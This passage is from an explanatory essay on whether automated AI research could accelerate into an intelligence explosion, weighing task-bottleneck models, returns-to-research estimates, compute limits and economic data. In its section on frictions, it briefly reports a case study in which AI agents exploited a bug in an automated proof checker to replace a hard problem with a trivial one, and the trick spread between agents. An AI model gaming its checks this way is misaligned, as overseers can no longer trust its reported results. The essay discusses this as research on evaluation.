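The inputs that varied in that study were people. A θ of −1 means that a team's output is closer to the level of its weaker members than to that of its stronger ones, but the same may not hold for tasks. A weak statistician can spoil a paper because nobody else on the team knows enough statistics to notice, whereas a capable AI might check the statistics, the chemistry and its own work. The differences in ability between colleagues in the study are also far smaller than a hundredfold change in productivity. So −1 is a sensible starting value, but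 using it for superintelligence means extrapolating a long way.

One of Jones's two rougher checks is whether failure at a single critical task ruins the whole project, as it often does in engineering. If so, θ can't be above zero, but that still leaves a wide range of possible speedups. At exactly zero, the speedup has no ceiling. At −0.1, unlimited productivity at existing machine tasks would make research about 86 times as fast, compared with 2.25 times at −1.

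His other, more informative check is whether progress sped up dramatically in a field that had already become vastly better at an important task. Economists rely heavily on regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. Jones says the calculations for one large regression would take him his whole life by hand but take his computer a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much. They still need good questions, suitable data, and some way of telling cause from coincidence.

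The example is persuasive about economics but doesn't determine θ. Nobody used to spend a lifetime on a single regression, so the comparison of speeds exaggerates what economists gained. A small effect could also mean that arithmetic was only ever a small part of the work. If it had taken up 5% of research budgets, making it free would speed up economics by at most 11% when θ is −1 and by 76% when θ is −0.1. Neither would look like an explosion, particularly in a field where it is hard to know how to measure progress, as Jones conceded in the San Francisco Fed talk.

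A more recent case is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists previously had to determine through slow and expensive laboratory work. It led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. Knowing a protein's shape helps in designing a drug that acts on it, but scientists still have to find a compound that is potent enough without serious side effects, and then test it. Jones expects AlphaFold to help, but not to make the discovery of cancer drugs anywhere near ten times as fast. He is probably right, although the lack of a surge in new drugs so far is weak evidence for his view, because drugs take so long to reach patients.

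AlphaFold also shows that how much AI speeds up research depends on the goal. AI has taken over most of the job of finding the shapes of proteins, and the speedup there is enormous. But finding those shapes is only one of many steps toward a new drug, and a drug for one disease is only one step toward longer life. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy or human health as a whole.

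### If AI changes the tasks

Jones's formula keeps the list of research tasks fixed while AI gets better at them. But new tools change which tasks researchers do, and this could make the acceleration smaller or larger than the model implies.

New tools can create work for people. Jones cites comments by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who pointed out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a high share of the important work. AI may also create work by producing more ideas and results that need checking. If AI can't check its own work reliably, ρ might stay high even as it becomes able to do more tasks.

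But researchers can choose projects that suit their tools. John Gustafson made a similar objection to Amdahl's law in 1988. He argued that people who get a faster computer usually take on a bigger problem instead of running the same program in less time, and that the part the computer does well makes up more of the bigger problem. Economists with modern software, for example, ask questions that need a million observations. If biologists found ways around slow experiments, as Amodei expects, that would, in Jones's terms, remove bottleneck tasks from the list.

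The model's most important assumption for the frontier claim is that people can already do every task, and do them all equally well. On a frontier problem, they may not be able to. If a proof needs an idea that nobody has had, output at that task is zero, and with θ below zero, progress on the whole problem is also zero, however well the other tasks go. An AI that supplied the idea would raise progress above zero, which no finite speedup can describe. The model therefore leaves out the case in which greater intelligence would matter most. Its figures are better suited to fields that are already advancing, where AI would do more cheaply what people can do now.

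The figures also apply to the short run. Further progress may become harder or easier as a field advances. Jones cites evidence that sustaining the same percentage growth becomes harder, both in the economy and in computer chips, so he expects a sudden improvement in AI to speed up progress more at first than later.

### AI research in the model

In his San Francisco Fed talk, Jones said that AI may have some of its biggest effects in computer science, particularly in developing machine-learning algorithms, because all of the work happens on a computer. If so, AI research would resemble the thinking-heavy field and could speed up by a factor of a hundred or more.

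However, not all work done on a computer is thinking. A training run takes up chips for hours or weeks, and a more intelligent researcher can't make those chips calculate any faster. The model therefore treats research compute more like equipment, such as a particle accelerator, than like thinking. Suppose an AI company spends half its research budget on experiments, and AI then does everything else for free. With θ at −1, research would go at most four times as fast if the company could spend the savings on more chips, and at most twice as fast if no more chips were available. If experiments took only a tenth of the budget, research would go at most 100 times as fast with more chips and 10 times as fast without them.

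These shares are made up, but they show that AI research could fall anywhere between the two imaginary fields. Much depends on whether cleverer researchers can manage with fewer experiments, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that research compute and thinking can easily substitute for each other in one model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

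Tasks that only people can do would set a separate limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a similar task model to AI research, with somewhat weaker bottlenecks (equivalent to a θ of about −0.64) and a fixed number of researchers. Even with unlimited AI labour, automating half the tasks would allow at most about six times as much research as the same people could do alone. Automating 90% would raise the limit to roughly 370 times. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so these limits apply only to the thinking involved in research.

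Research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth trying, may well be one of the tasks that people keep. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a lack of taste as an example of why AI agents might help with only some parts of the research process. Taste would also affect how much research compute limits progress, since a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. It would therefore matter whether AI is more intelligent or merely cheaper, because a million extra copies with poor taste would mostly add to the experiments waiting for the same chips.

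## Models of AI research that feeds on itself

Jones's model shows how much a given improvement in AI would speed up research. It doesn't include the better AI that the faster research would then produce, and the feedback claim is about many such rounds of improvement. Good had assumed that each machine would improve on the last enough to keep the process going. Later writers have tried to work out what that assumption requires.

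In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used the name "proportionality thesis" for the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people built a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each machine built another 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th machine would be more than ten times as intelligent as the people who started. Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns could make the thesis false, but he thought that small differences in ability already had large effects on design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing so important. This shows that talent matters, but not that the gains would stay proportionate far beyond Turing's level. The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes to build. If each took twice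 as long as the one before, the machines would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, analyzed AI self-improvement as a form of investment. An AI uses its thinking to improve itself, which lets it think more or better, and it can put that gain into the next improvement. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each splitting atom causes more than one other to split, on average, and otherwise dies out. He drew part of his evidence from evolution. Natural selection gave humans brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years, and he saw no sign that each step had taken much more selection than the last. That counts against very steeply diminishing returns in brains. This evidence is hard to turn into a prediction about AI research, which depends on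 researchers' time and computing power rather than natural selection, and Yudkowsky himself presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

### The basic condition

Economists who study innovation have an equation that makes the problem more measurable. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a developer gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let R be the amount of research that goes into improving it. Then

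growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. (It has nothing to do with the λ in Jones's model, which stood for the rise in machines' productivity.) At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 29% if the number of researchers stays the same.

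If AI does all the research, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. The growth rate then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency speeds up progress by 52% through extra researchers and slows it by 29% because problems get harder, so the next doubling takes about 0.93 times as long. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and the slowdown is 41%, so each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* expresses the same condition as the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Growth is steady if output doubles exactly once and accelerates if it doubles more than once.

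The equation can't hold forever when r is above 1. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings fit into 15 years. No real technology could do that, so something outside the equation must eventually stop it.

### The initial jump and what follows

Full automation would also speed up research as soon as it arrived. Eth and Davidson, like GovAI, expect it to add a huge number of AI researchers. At λ = 0.6, a hundredfold increase in research input would make progress about 16 times as fast. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden treat this initial speed-up separately from r, which determines whether the new pace then fades, holds steady or keeps rising in an intelligence explosion.

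The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first doubling would take a year without the jump:

| r | After full automation | Ten doublings without a jump | Ten doublings after a 16-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The speed-up fades | 16.7 years | 13 months |
| 1 | The speed-up lasts | 10 years | 8 months |
| 1.2 | The speed-up grows | 7.5 years | 6 months |

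Over ten doublings, the jump makes far more difference than r. With r at 0.8, there is no explosion, but efficiency still improves a thousandfold in about a year, and the pace takes about 27 doublings to fall back to its level before the jump. So an r below 1 doesn't mean that automated research would be slow. But a jump this large requires enough computing power for a hundred times as many researchers to test their ideas. The thousandfold gain also requires that software efficiency can double ten more times, and Davidson and Houlden include the distance to software's limits as a separate part of their model.

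### Estimating r from past progress

One can estimate r from historical growth rates. If efficiency has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers also grew steadily, the extra researchers must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find. In that case, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

Eth and Davidson measured efficiency gains by how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance fell. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. By an informal estimate, the cost of running language models halved every 3.6 months, although cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling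 time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running language models.

The answer depends heavily on which of these figures is right. Tadepalli cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the rate implied by each doubling time by that growth gives an r of 0.6 for 16 months, 1.2 for 8 months, 1.6 for 6 months and 2.7 for 3.6 months. The confidence interval for the 8-month figure alone gives an r anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.9.

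Other researchers have reached similarly uncertain results. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, while Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli's comparison of the published estimates gives these figures:

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
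| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI and computing | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The measures of research input are also poor. For example, counting papers in one field misses ideas that AI companies take from other fields or from universities.

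Software can also improve in ways other than efficiency. OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by training it to hold a useful conversation, which made it much more valuable without reducing the compute needed to reach a given test score. Eth and Davidson think such gains in capability may matter more than efficiency gains. If so, estimates that ignore them could be too low.

The estimates could also be far too high for another reason. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Tadepalli includes in his calculation, retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The other changes improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold in 11 years. On that figure alone, r would be about 0.1. This is probably too low, since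 developers already train at a large scale and can look for ideas that work there. But they made the past gains while computing power was growing enormously, and they may not be able to keep up that pace on a fixed set of chips.

### More AI workers and fewer human tasks

The basic equation treats a large number of mediocre researchers as equal to a smaller number of brilliant ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates how efficiently AI does the research tasks it can already do from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. In this model, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

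If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at its own tasks, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in Jones's model. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. The number of AI researchers that the chips can run doesn't grow, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than research staff, which gives his r of 1.07. He measures capability by the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI system completes it with a 50% success rate. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives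 a return on capability of 3.45, well above 1.

He then drew random values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

The capability figure is probably less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's 96 test tasks. METR chose those tasks partly because it could time people on them and score the results, and they may include nothing like deciding which line of research to pursue over the next year. Tadepalli also counts AI that is better than the best people at a task as merely more efficient, so his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

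### Whether thinking can replace experiments

All these estimates assume that research input grows with the number of AI researchers, even if the computing power for their experiments does not. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu test that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They combine research compute and thinking in a formula like Jones's and use a number, σ (sigma), to describe how easily one replaces the other.

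If σ is above 1, experiments and thinking are substitutes, and an r above 1 is enough for acceleration. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research input has a ceiling, like output in Kording and Marinescu's formula. Progress then accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, the boost from extra researchers shrinks in proportion to the importance of experiments. For example, if experiments and thinking matter equally, an r of 1.2 falls to 0.6.

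They estimated σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Companies that can easily replace one input with another buy much more of whichever gets cheaper. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers, and these companies bought far more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

But the models they were building also grew. If a company gets ten times the computing power but its best model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to full size instead of raw computing power, they found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing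 without extra experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because they rest on 27 yearly observations and the companies didn't publish how much computing power they used for research. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for work other than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

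The main disagreement is whether researchers need full-size experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms let experiments and training runs use less compute, so researchers could run more and more of them on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this advantage disappears because the developer uses the efficiency gain to build a more capable full-size AI model, and a full-size experiment still takes as much compute as before. The answer may depend on the idea. Researchers can test some ways of filtering training data on a small model, but an idea that works only at large scale needs a large test. If AI became much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, research compute would limit progress much less.

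### A calibration against current models

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid this dispute by measuring the strength of the whole loop. In their simplest version, AI capabilities accelerate without more people or chips if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research, again called r, is measured as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale using the curve-fitting method of Ho and colleagues. In past data, each doubling of training compute was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points on the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency produces the same gain.

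For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must then roughly double the amount of effective research, which means each point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase in their productivity. That is about 9% for each of the 16 points, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and engineers' productivity gains overstate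 the gain to research as a whole.

The gap between 9% and 15% closes if one input changes. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the return to research would roughly double and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The recent figure may also be higher than the 9% average. It would be 19% if engineers' productivity had doubled over the last four points alone. However, research input may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding systems internally grew a hundredfold in six months.

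Even a loop that passes the test might not keep passing it for long. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double its speed by rewriting it. They also think AI might improve faster and faster at narrow work whose results are easy to check, such as optimizing code, while improving more slowly at the broader work that matters to the economy.

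Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. These economic loops add to the software loop, so a software loop with a little over half the strength needed to accelerate on its own could still be part of a larger loop that accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower because companies have to wait for factories and power stations.

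### Delay and the exhaustion of ideas

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemics. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average. His equivalent for AI research is

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives ÷ how much harder further progress becomes

Suppose that an improvement in AI could make research 3% more productive, that half of this gain survives testing, training and release, and that the next improvement is 1% harder to find. The reproduction number is then 1.5, and small gains grow with each round of development. If the number were below 1, they would shrink. In the basic model, more money or people can speed up progress without changing the number, so a company can improve its AI very quickly without a self-amplifying loop. A loop with a number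 above 1 can also be too slow at first for anyone to notice.

The time between generations limits how fast the loop can run, because an improvement in AI speeds up research only after the developer has built it into a working successor. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, a small gain can grow by at most about 50% every six months, no matter how much research the developer does. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training runs, which would relax this limit.

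Ideas can also run out. As developers approach the limit of what one general approach to AI can achieve, each further step gets harder, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new approach could raise it again, so progress might come in several bursts. Burtsev simulated this, placing human-level AI halfway between today's systems and the limit of the current approach, and superintelligence at 80% of the way:

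| Strength of feedback | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Weak | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The dates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback and he chose the baseline to match expert surveys, so the differences between rows are more useful. With weak feedback, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than with no feedback. Stronger feedback shortens the later stage far more than the earlier one, because its effects have had more time to build up by then.

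Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to affect research, but in the last row superintelligence arrives less than half a year after human-level AI. The systems whose improvements made that last step so fast were therefore all below human level. A transition this rapid wouldn't depend on Good's ultraintelligent designer.

Labs can also speed up one another's research. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.6 alone, and each passes on enough ideas or tools to add 0.5 to the other's. Together they reach 1.1, so gains grow even though neither lab could sustain the loop alone. Someone studying only one company's records could miss this effect.

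### Frictions that the equations leave out

AI research that feeds on itself needs a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls this the evaluation problem. Developers can't check an AI's answers against human ones once it is well beyond people, and a system under strong pressure to raise a score may exploit faults in the scoring. In one case study in the report, AI agents were proving mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference when one of them found a bug in the automated proof checker. The bug let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. In an AI company, such an error could make software efficiency appear to double even though the next generation of AI systems was no better at research.

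This problem may be less severe in parts of AI research that have an independent test. For example, people can check whether a new algorithm trains a model with half the chips by counting the chips used. They will have more trouble checking whether the resulting model has better judgement about research, an ability the loop would increasingly depend on.

Physical work also limits the loop. Genewein and colleagues point out that even AI researchers working at superhuman speed couldn't speed up chip manufacturing without limit. A company could multiply its AI researchers about twentyfold in hours by giving them chips it was using for something else, or in weeks by installing more. But a better chip design adds nothing until a factory has made the chips. Most of the models above hold the number of chips fixed, so slow manufacturing wouldn't prevent the software explosion they describe. It would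 matter a great deal if the software loop were too weak to cause an explosion by itself.

Genewein and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI trained on human writing can't form fundamentally new concepts. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If the next approach to AI needs a fundamentally new concept, the loop could run out of ideas that build on existing concepts, then slow down until people, or AI that learns from its own experiments, supplied the new one. They present this as a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because nobody knows beforehand which advances need new concepts.

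### The missing measurements

The models differ less in their logic than in the values of a few numbers. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. That ranking applies only to his model, which leaves out experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the most important unknown is σ, whose value can rule out an explosion even when r is well above 1. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point, and found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for research.

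Companies could measure some of these quantities directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little and doubling both would add a lot, experiments are the bottleneck. They also propose a randomized trial to measure how much using a more capable AI raises researchers' productivity.

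## Economic and publication data on research and ordinary work

Whether superintelligence would matter most on frontier problems depends on how much it would matter for everything else it could do, including ordinary work such as bookkeeping, selling houses and answering customers' questions. The models in the last two sections estimate how fast research might go, but not whether faster research would be worth more than cheaper ordinary work. Economists have decades of data on both research and ordinary work.

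### The case for ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that ordinary work would gain more from AI than R&D would. They start from growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its causes. Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year. About half of that came from giving workers more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity growth, the part that more labour and equipment don't explain.

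The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 of those 0.8 points to research that private firms paid for. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public research, so research accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. They credit much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. On these figures, doubling all labour would raise output by 52%, and doubling research would raise it by about 9%. The country spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. They conclude that an AI able to do any job would create most of its value in ordinary work, though they accept that using it only for research would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

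However, Erdil and Barnett's two ratios together favour research when AI workers are scarce. If 1% more labour costs 20 times as much as 1% more research but adds only five times as much output, an extra dollar of research adds about four times as much output as an extra dollar of ordinary labour. Research takes longer to pay off, which narrows the gap. The ordinary economy is so large that it could employ far more AI workers, so Erdil and Barnett could be right about the total even if the first million AI workers would do more good in laboratories. Neither ratio measures the effect of workers becoming more intelligent, which is the subject of the frontier claim.

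Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate most ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job. They listed 14 tasks of medical scientists, such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications. They judged that reasoning alone would be enough for only six of the 14, and for only one of the five most important.

Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which doesn't require preparing tissue samples. The order of automation has also been less tidy than predicted. The economist Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion that AI began to take over mathematicians' work before truck drivers' work, and that long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than a decade ago. But solving hard problems is only part of a mathematician's job, so this doesn't refute a prediction about whole jobs.

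### What society gets from research

Growth accounting probably understates research's contribution, because better technology often makes new equipment worth buying. In the standard theory of growth, if output rises by 0.6% for each 1% of extra labour, 0.4 points of technological progress lead to about 0.67 points of growth once firms have invested in response. That would raise research's share of growth from a fifth to about a third, still well under half.

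Spillovers, the benefits of research to people who didn't pay for it, are harder to measure. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated them in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) by imagining that a country stopped all research for a year. If research drives growth, the country would permanently be a year behind where it would have been.

Suppose growth is 1.9% a year, research costs 3% of output, and people value next year's income 5% less than this year's. Losing 1.9% of output every year is equivalent to losing 38% of one year's output now. Dividing that by the 3% spent on research gives a benefit of about $13 for each dollar. Jones and Summers made conservative allowances for delays and other sources of growth, and still found it hard to get an average return below $4. Adding benefits to health and other countries could raise the return above $20.

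The calculation depends heavily on how much growth research causes. If research causes 0.4 percentage points of growth instead of 1.9, the same arithmetic gives about $2.70 per dollar. Erdil and Barnett doubt that research could explain most productivity growth, because productivity varies between countries and periods for many other reasons. Even if research explained all of it, they say, a 1% increase in research would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of a 1% increase in labour. This answers the objection about totals, but the same figures would make a dollar of research about ten times as valuable as a dollar of ordinary labour.

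Spillovers also mean that the most valuable uses of AI are not necessarily the most profitable. A firm that captures little of the benefit of its research has little reason to assign scarce AI workers to it. AI research may be an exception, since a developer can keep a better training method secret and use it in every model it sells. Commercial incentives could therefore favour AI research over cancer research even if cancer research would benefit society more.

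### A century of progress in ten years

All these estimates come from a period when research effort grew slowly, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of a sudden abundance of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows about 4% a year and argues that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched the human total. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold, which together give the 25-fold figure. Costs have continued to fall, by about 13-fold a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

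Forethought then calculates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade, nearly doubling every year, to produce as much technological progress as a century would at recent rates. Its model has the same two kinds of diminishing returns as the basic equation in the last section.

In the paper's conservative scenario, AI reaches parity with human researchers just as developers run out of power for larger training runs, and no software feedback loop begins. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, that growth yields more than 300 years of progress.

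The 600-fold figure depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. With human effort growing 4% a year, the basic equation requires about an 850-fold increase if there is no duplication, and about an 8,000-fold increase if λ is 0.6. Both are far below ten million, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The answer depends much more on whether thinking can make up for slow experiments and scarce equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for these bottlenecks by requiring ten times as much additional thinking, which is enough only if the bottlenecks are fairly weak. In Jones's model with θ at −1, no amount of thinking produces a tenfold acceleration while people still do at least half of their research tasks.

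The paper gives some reasons for optimism. With abundant thinking available, AI researchers could plan each experiment in great detail, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. The paper also argues that progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That may be true as an average across fields, but patients waiting for new drugs would see no benefit if medicine stood still. The argument therefore supports a large effect on some frontier problems better than on frontier problems in general.

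### Harder ideas and modest accelerations

The best-known evidence that new ideas take more and more research effort is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). The paper measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, estimated from research spending and wages. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

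This makes a large supply of AI systems that can do research more valuable. If steady progress requires ever more researchers, it will slow when the number of people available stops growing, and AI could supply the additional researchers.

But it also means the effect of a single increase in research effort soon wears off. Suppose AI suddenly makes research effort across the economy ten times as large and progress ten times as fast. Progress that used to take 13 years would then take 1.3, after which research would be half as productive and progress only five times as fast as before. Keeping the tenfold pace would require doubling research effort every 1.3 years. That would be possible if AI effort grew fivefold a year, but not if the number of AI researchers stayed fixed.

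The figures also don't show why research productivity fell, and the chip data fit two explanations. Researchers may have already found the easiest improvements, in which case a superintelligence would face the same harder problems. Or the burden of knowledge may have slowed people down, in which case AI could recover some of the lost productivity.

A tenfold acceleration is a very high bar, since a much smaller one can have a large effect. In Jones's example, growth rises from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, and living standards rise about fiftyfold over 150 years (47-fold before rounding), compared with about 14.5-fold at the old rate. People would be more than three times as rich as they would otherwise have been.

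The difference builds up slowly. After ten years, people would be only about 8% richer than without the acceleration, and many might not credit AI. The example also assumes that growth stays at 2.6% for 150 years. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI would have to keep improving or multiplying to sustain that growth. If research now contributes only 0.4 percentage points of growth, its contribution would have to triple to supply the extra 0.8 points by itself.

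### More papers and a narrower science

Economic growth is a slow and indirect measure of science, so some researchers look at what scientists publish. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognize papers that used AI identified about 311,000 of them. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

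Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to take up AI, but that is less likely to be the whole explanation because the difference remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They still say they can't fully establish that AI was the cause.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They drew samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its most distant paper. This distance was 4.6% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers who follow up an AI paper build less on each other's results. Hao and colleagues think scientists use AI mostly where data are plentiful,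 which tends to mean established topics.

If so, AI has so far been more useful for working through known problems than for opening new ones, which counts somewhat against the frontier claim. But the narrowing is small, and AI papers make up less than 1% of the sample, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by 4.6%. Most of the papers also used older methods, such as image classifiers, which can't come up with research questions. The study excludes mathematics and computer science, where the case for superintelligence is strongest.

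AlphaFold seems instead to have broadened what biologists study. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. AI may therefore broaden a field when it supplies missing data, and narrow it when it works best on existing data. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had moved towards the newly mapped proteins.

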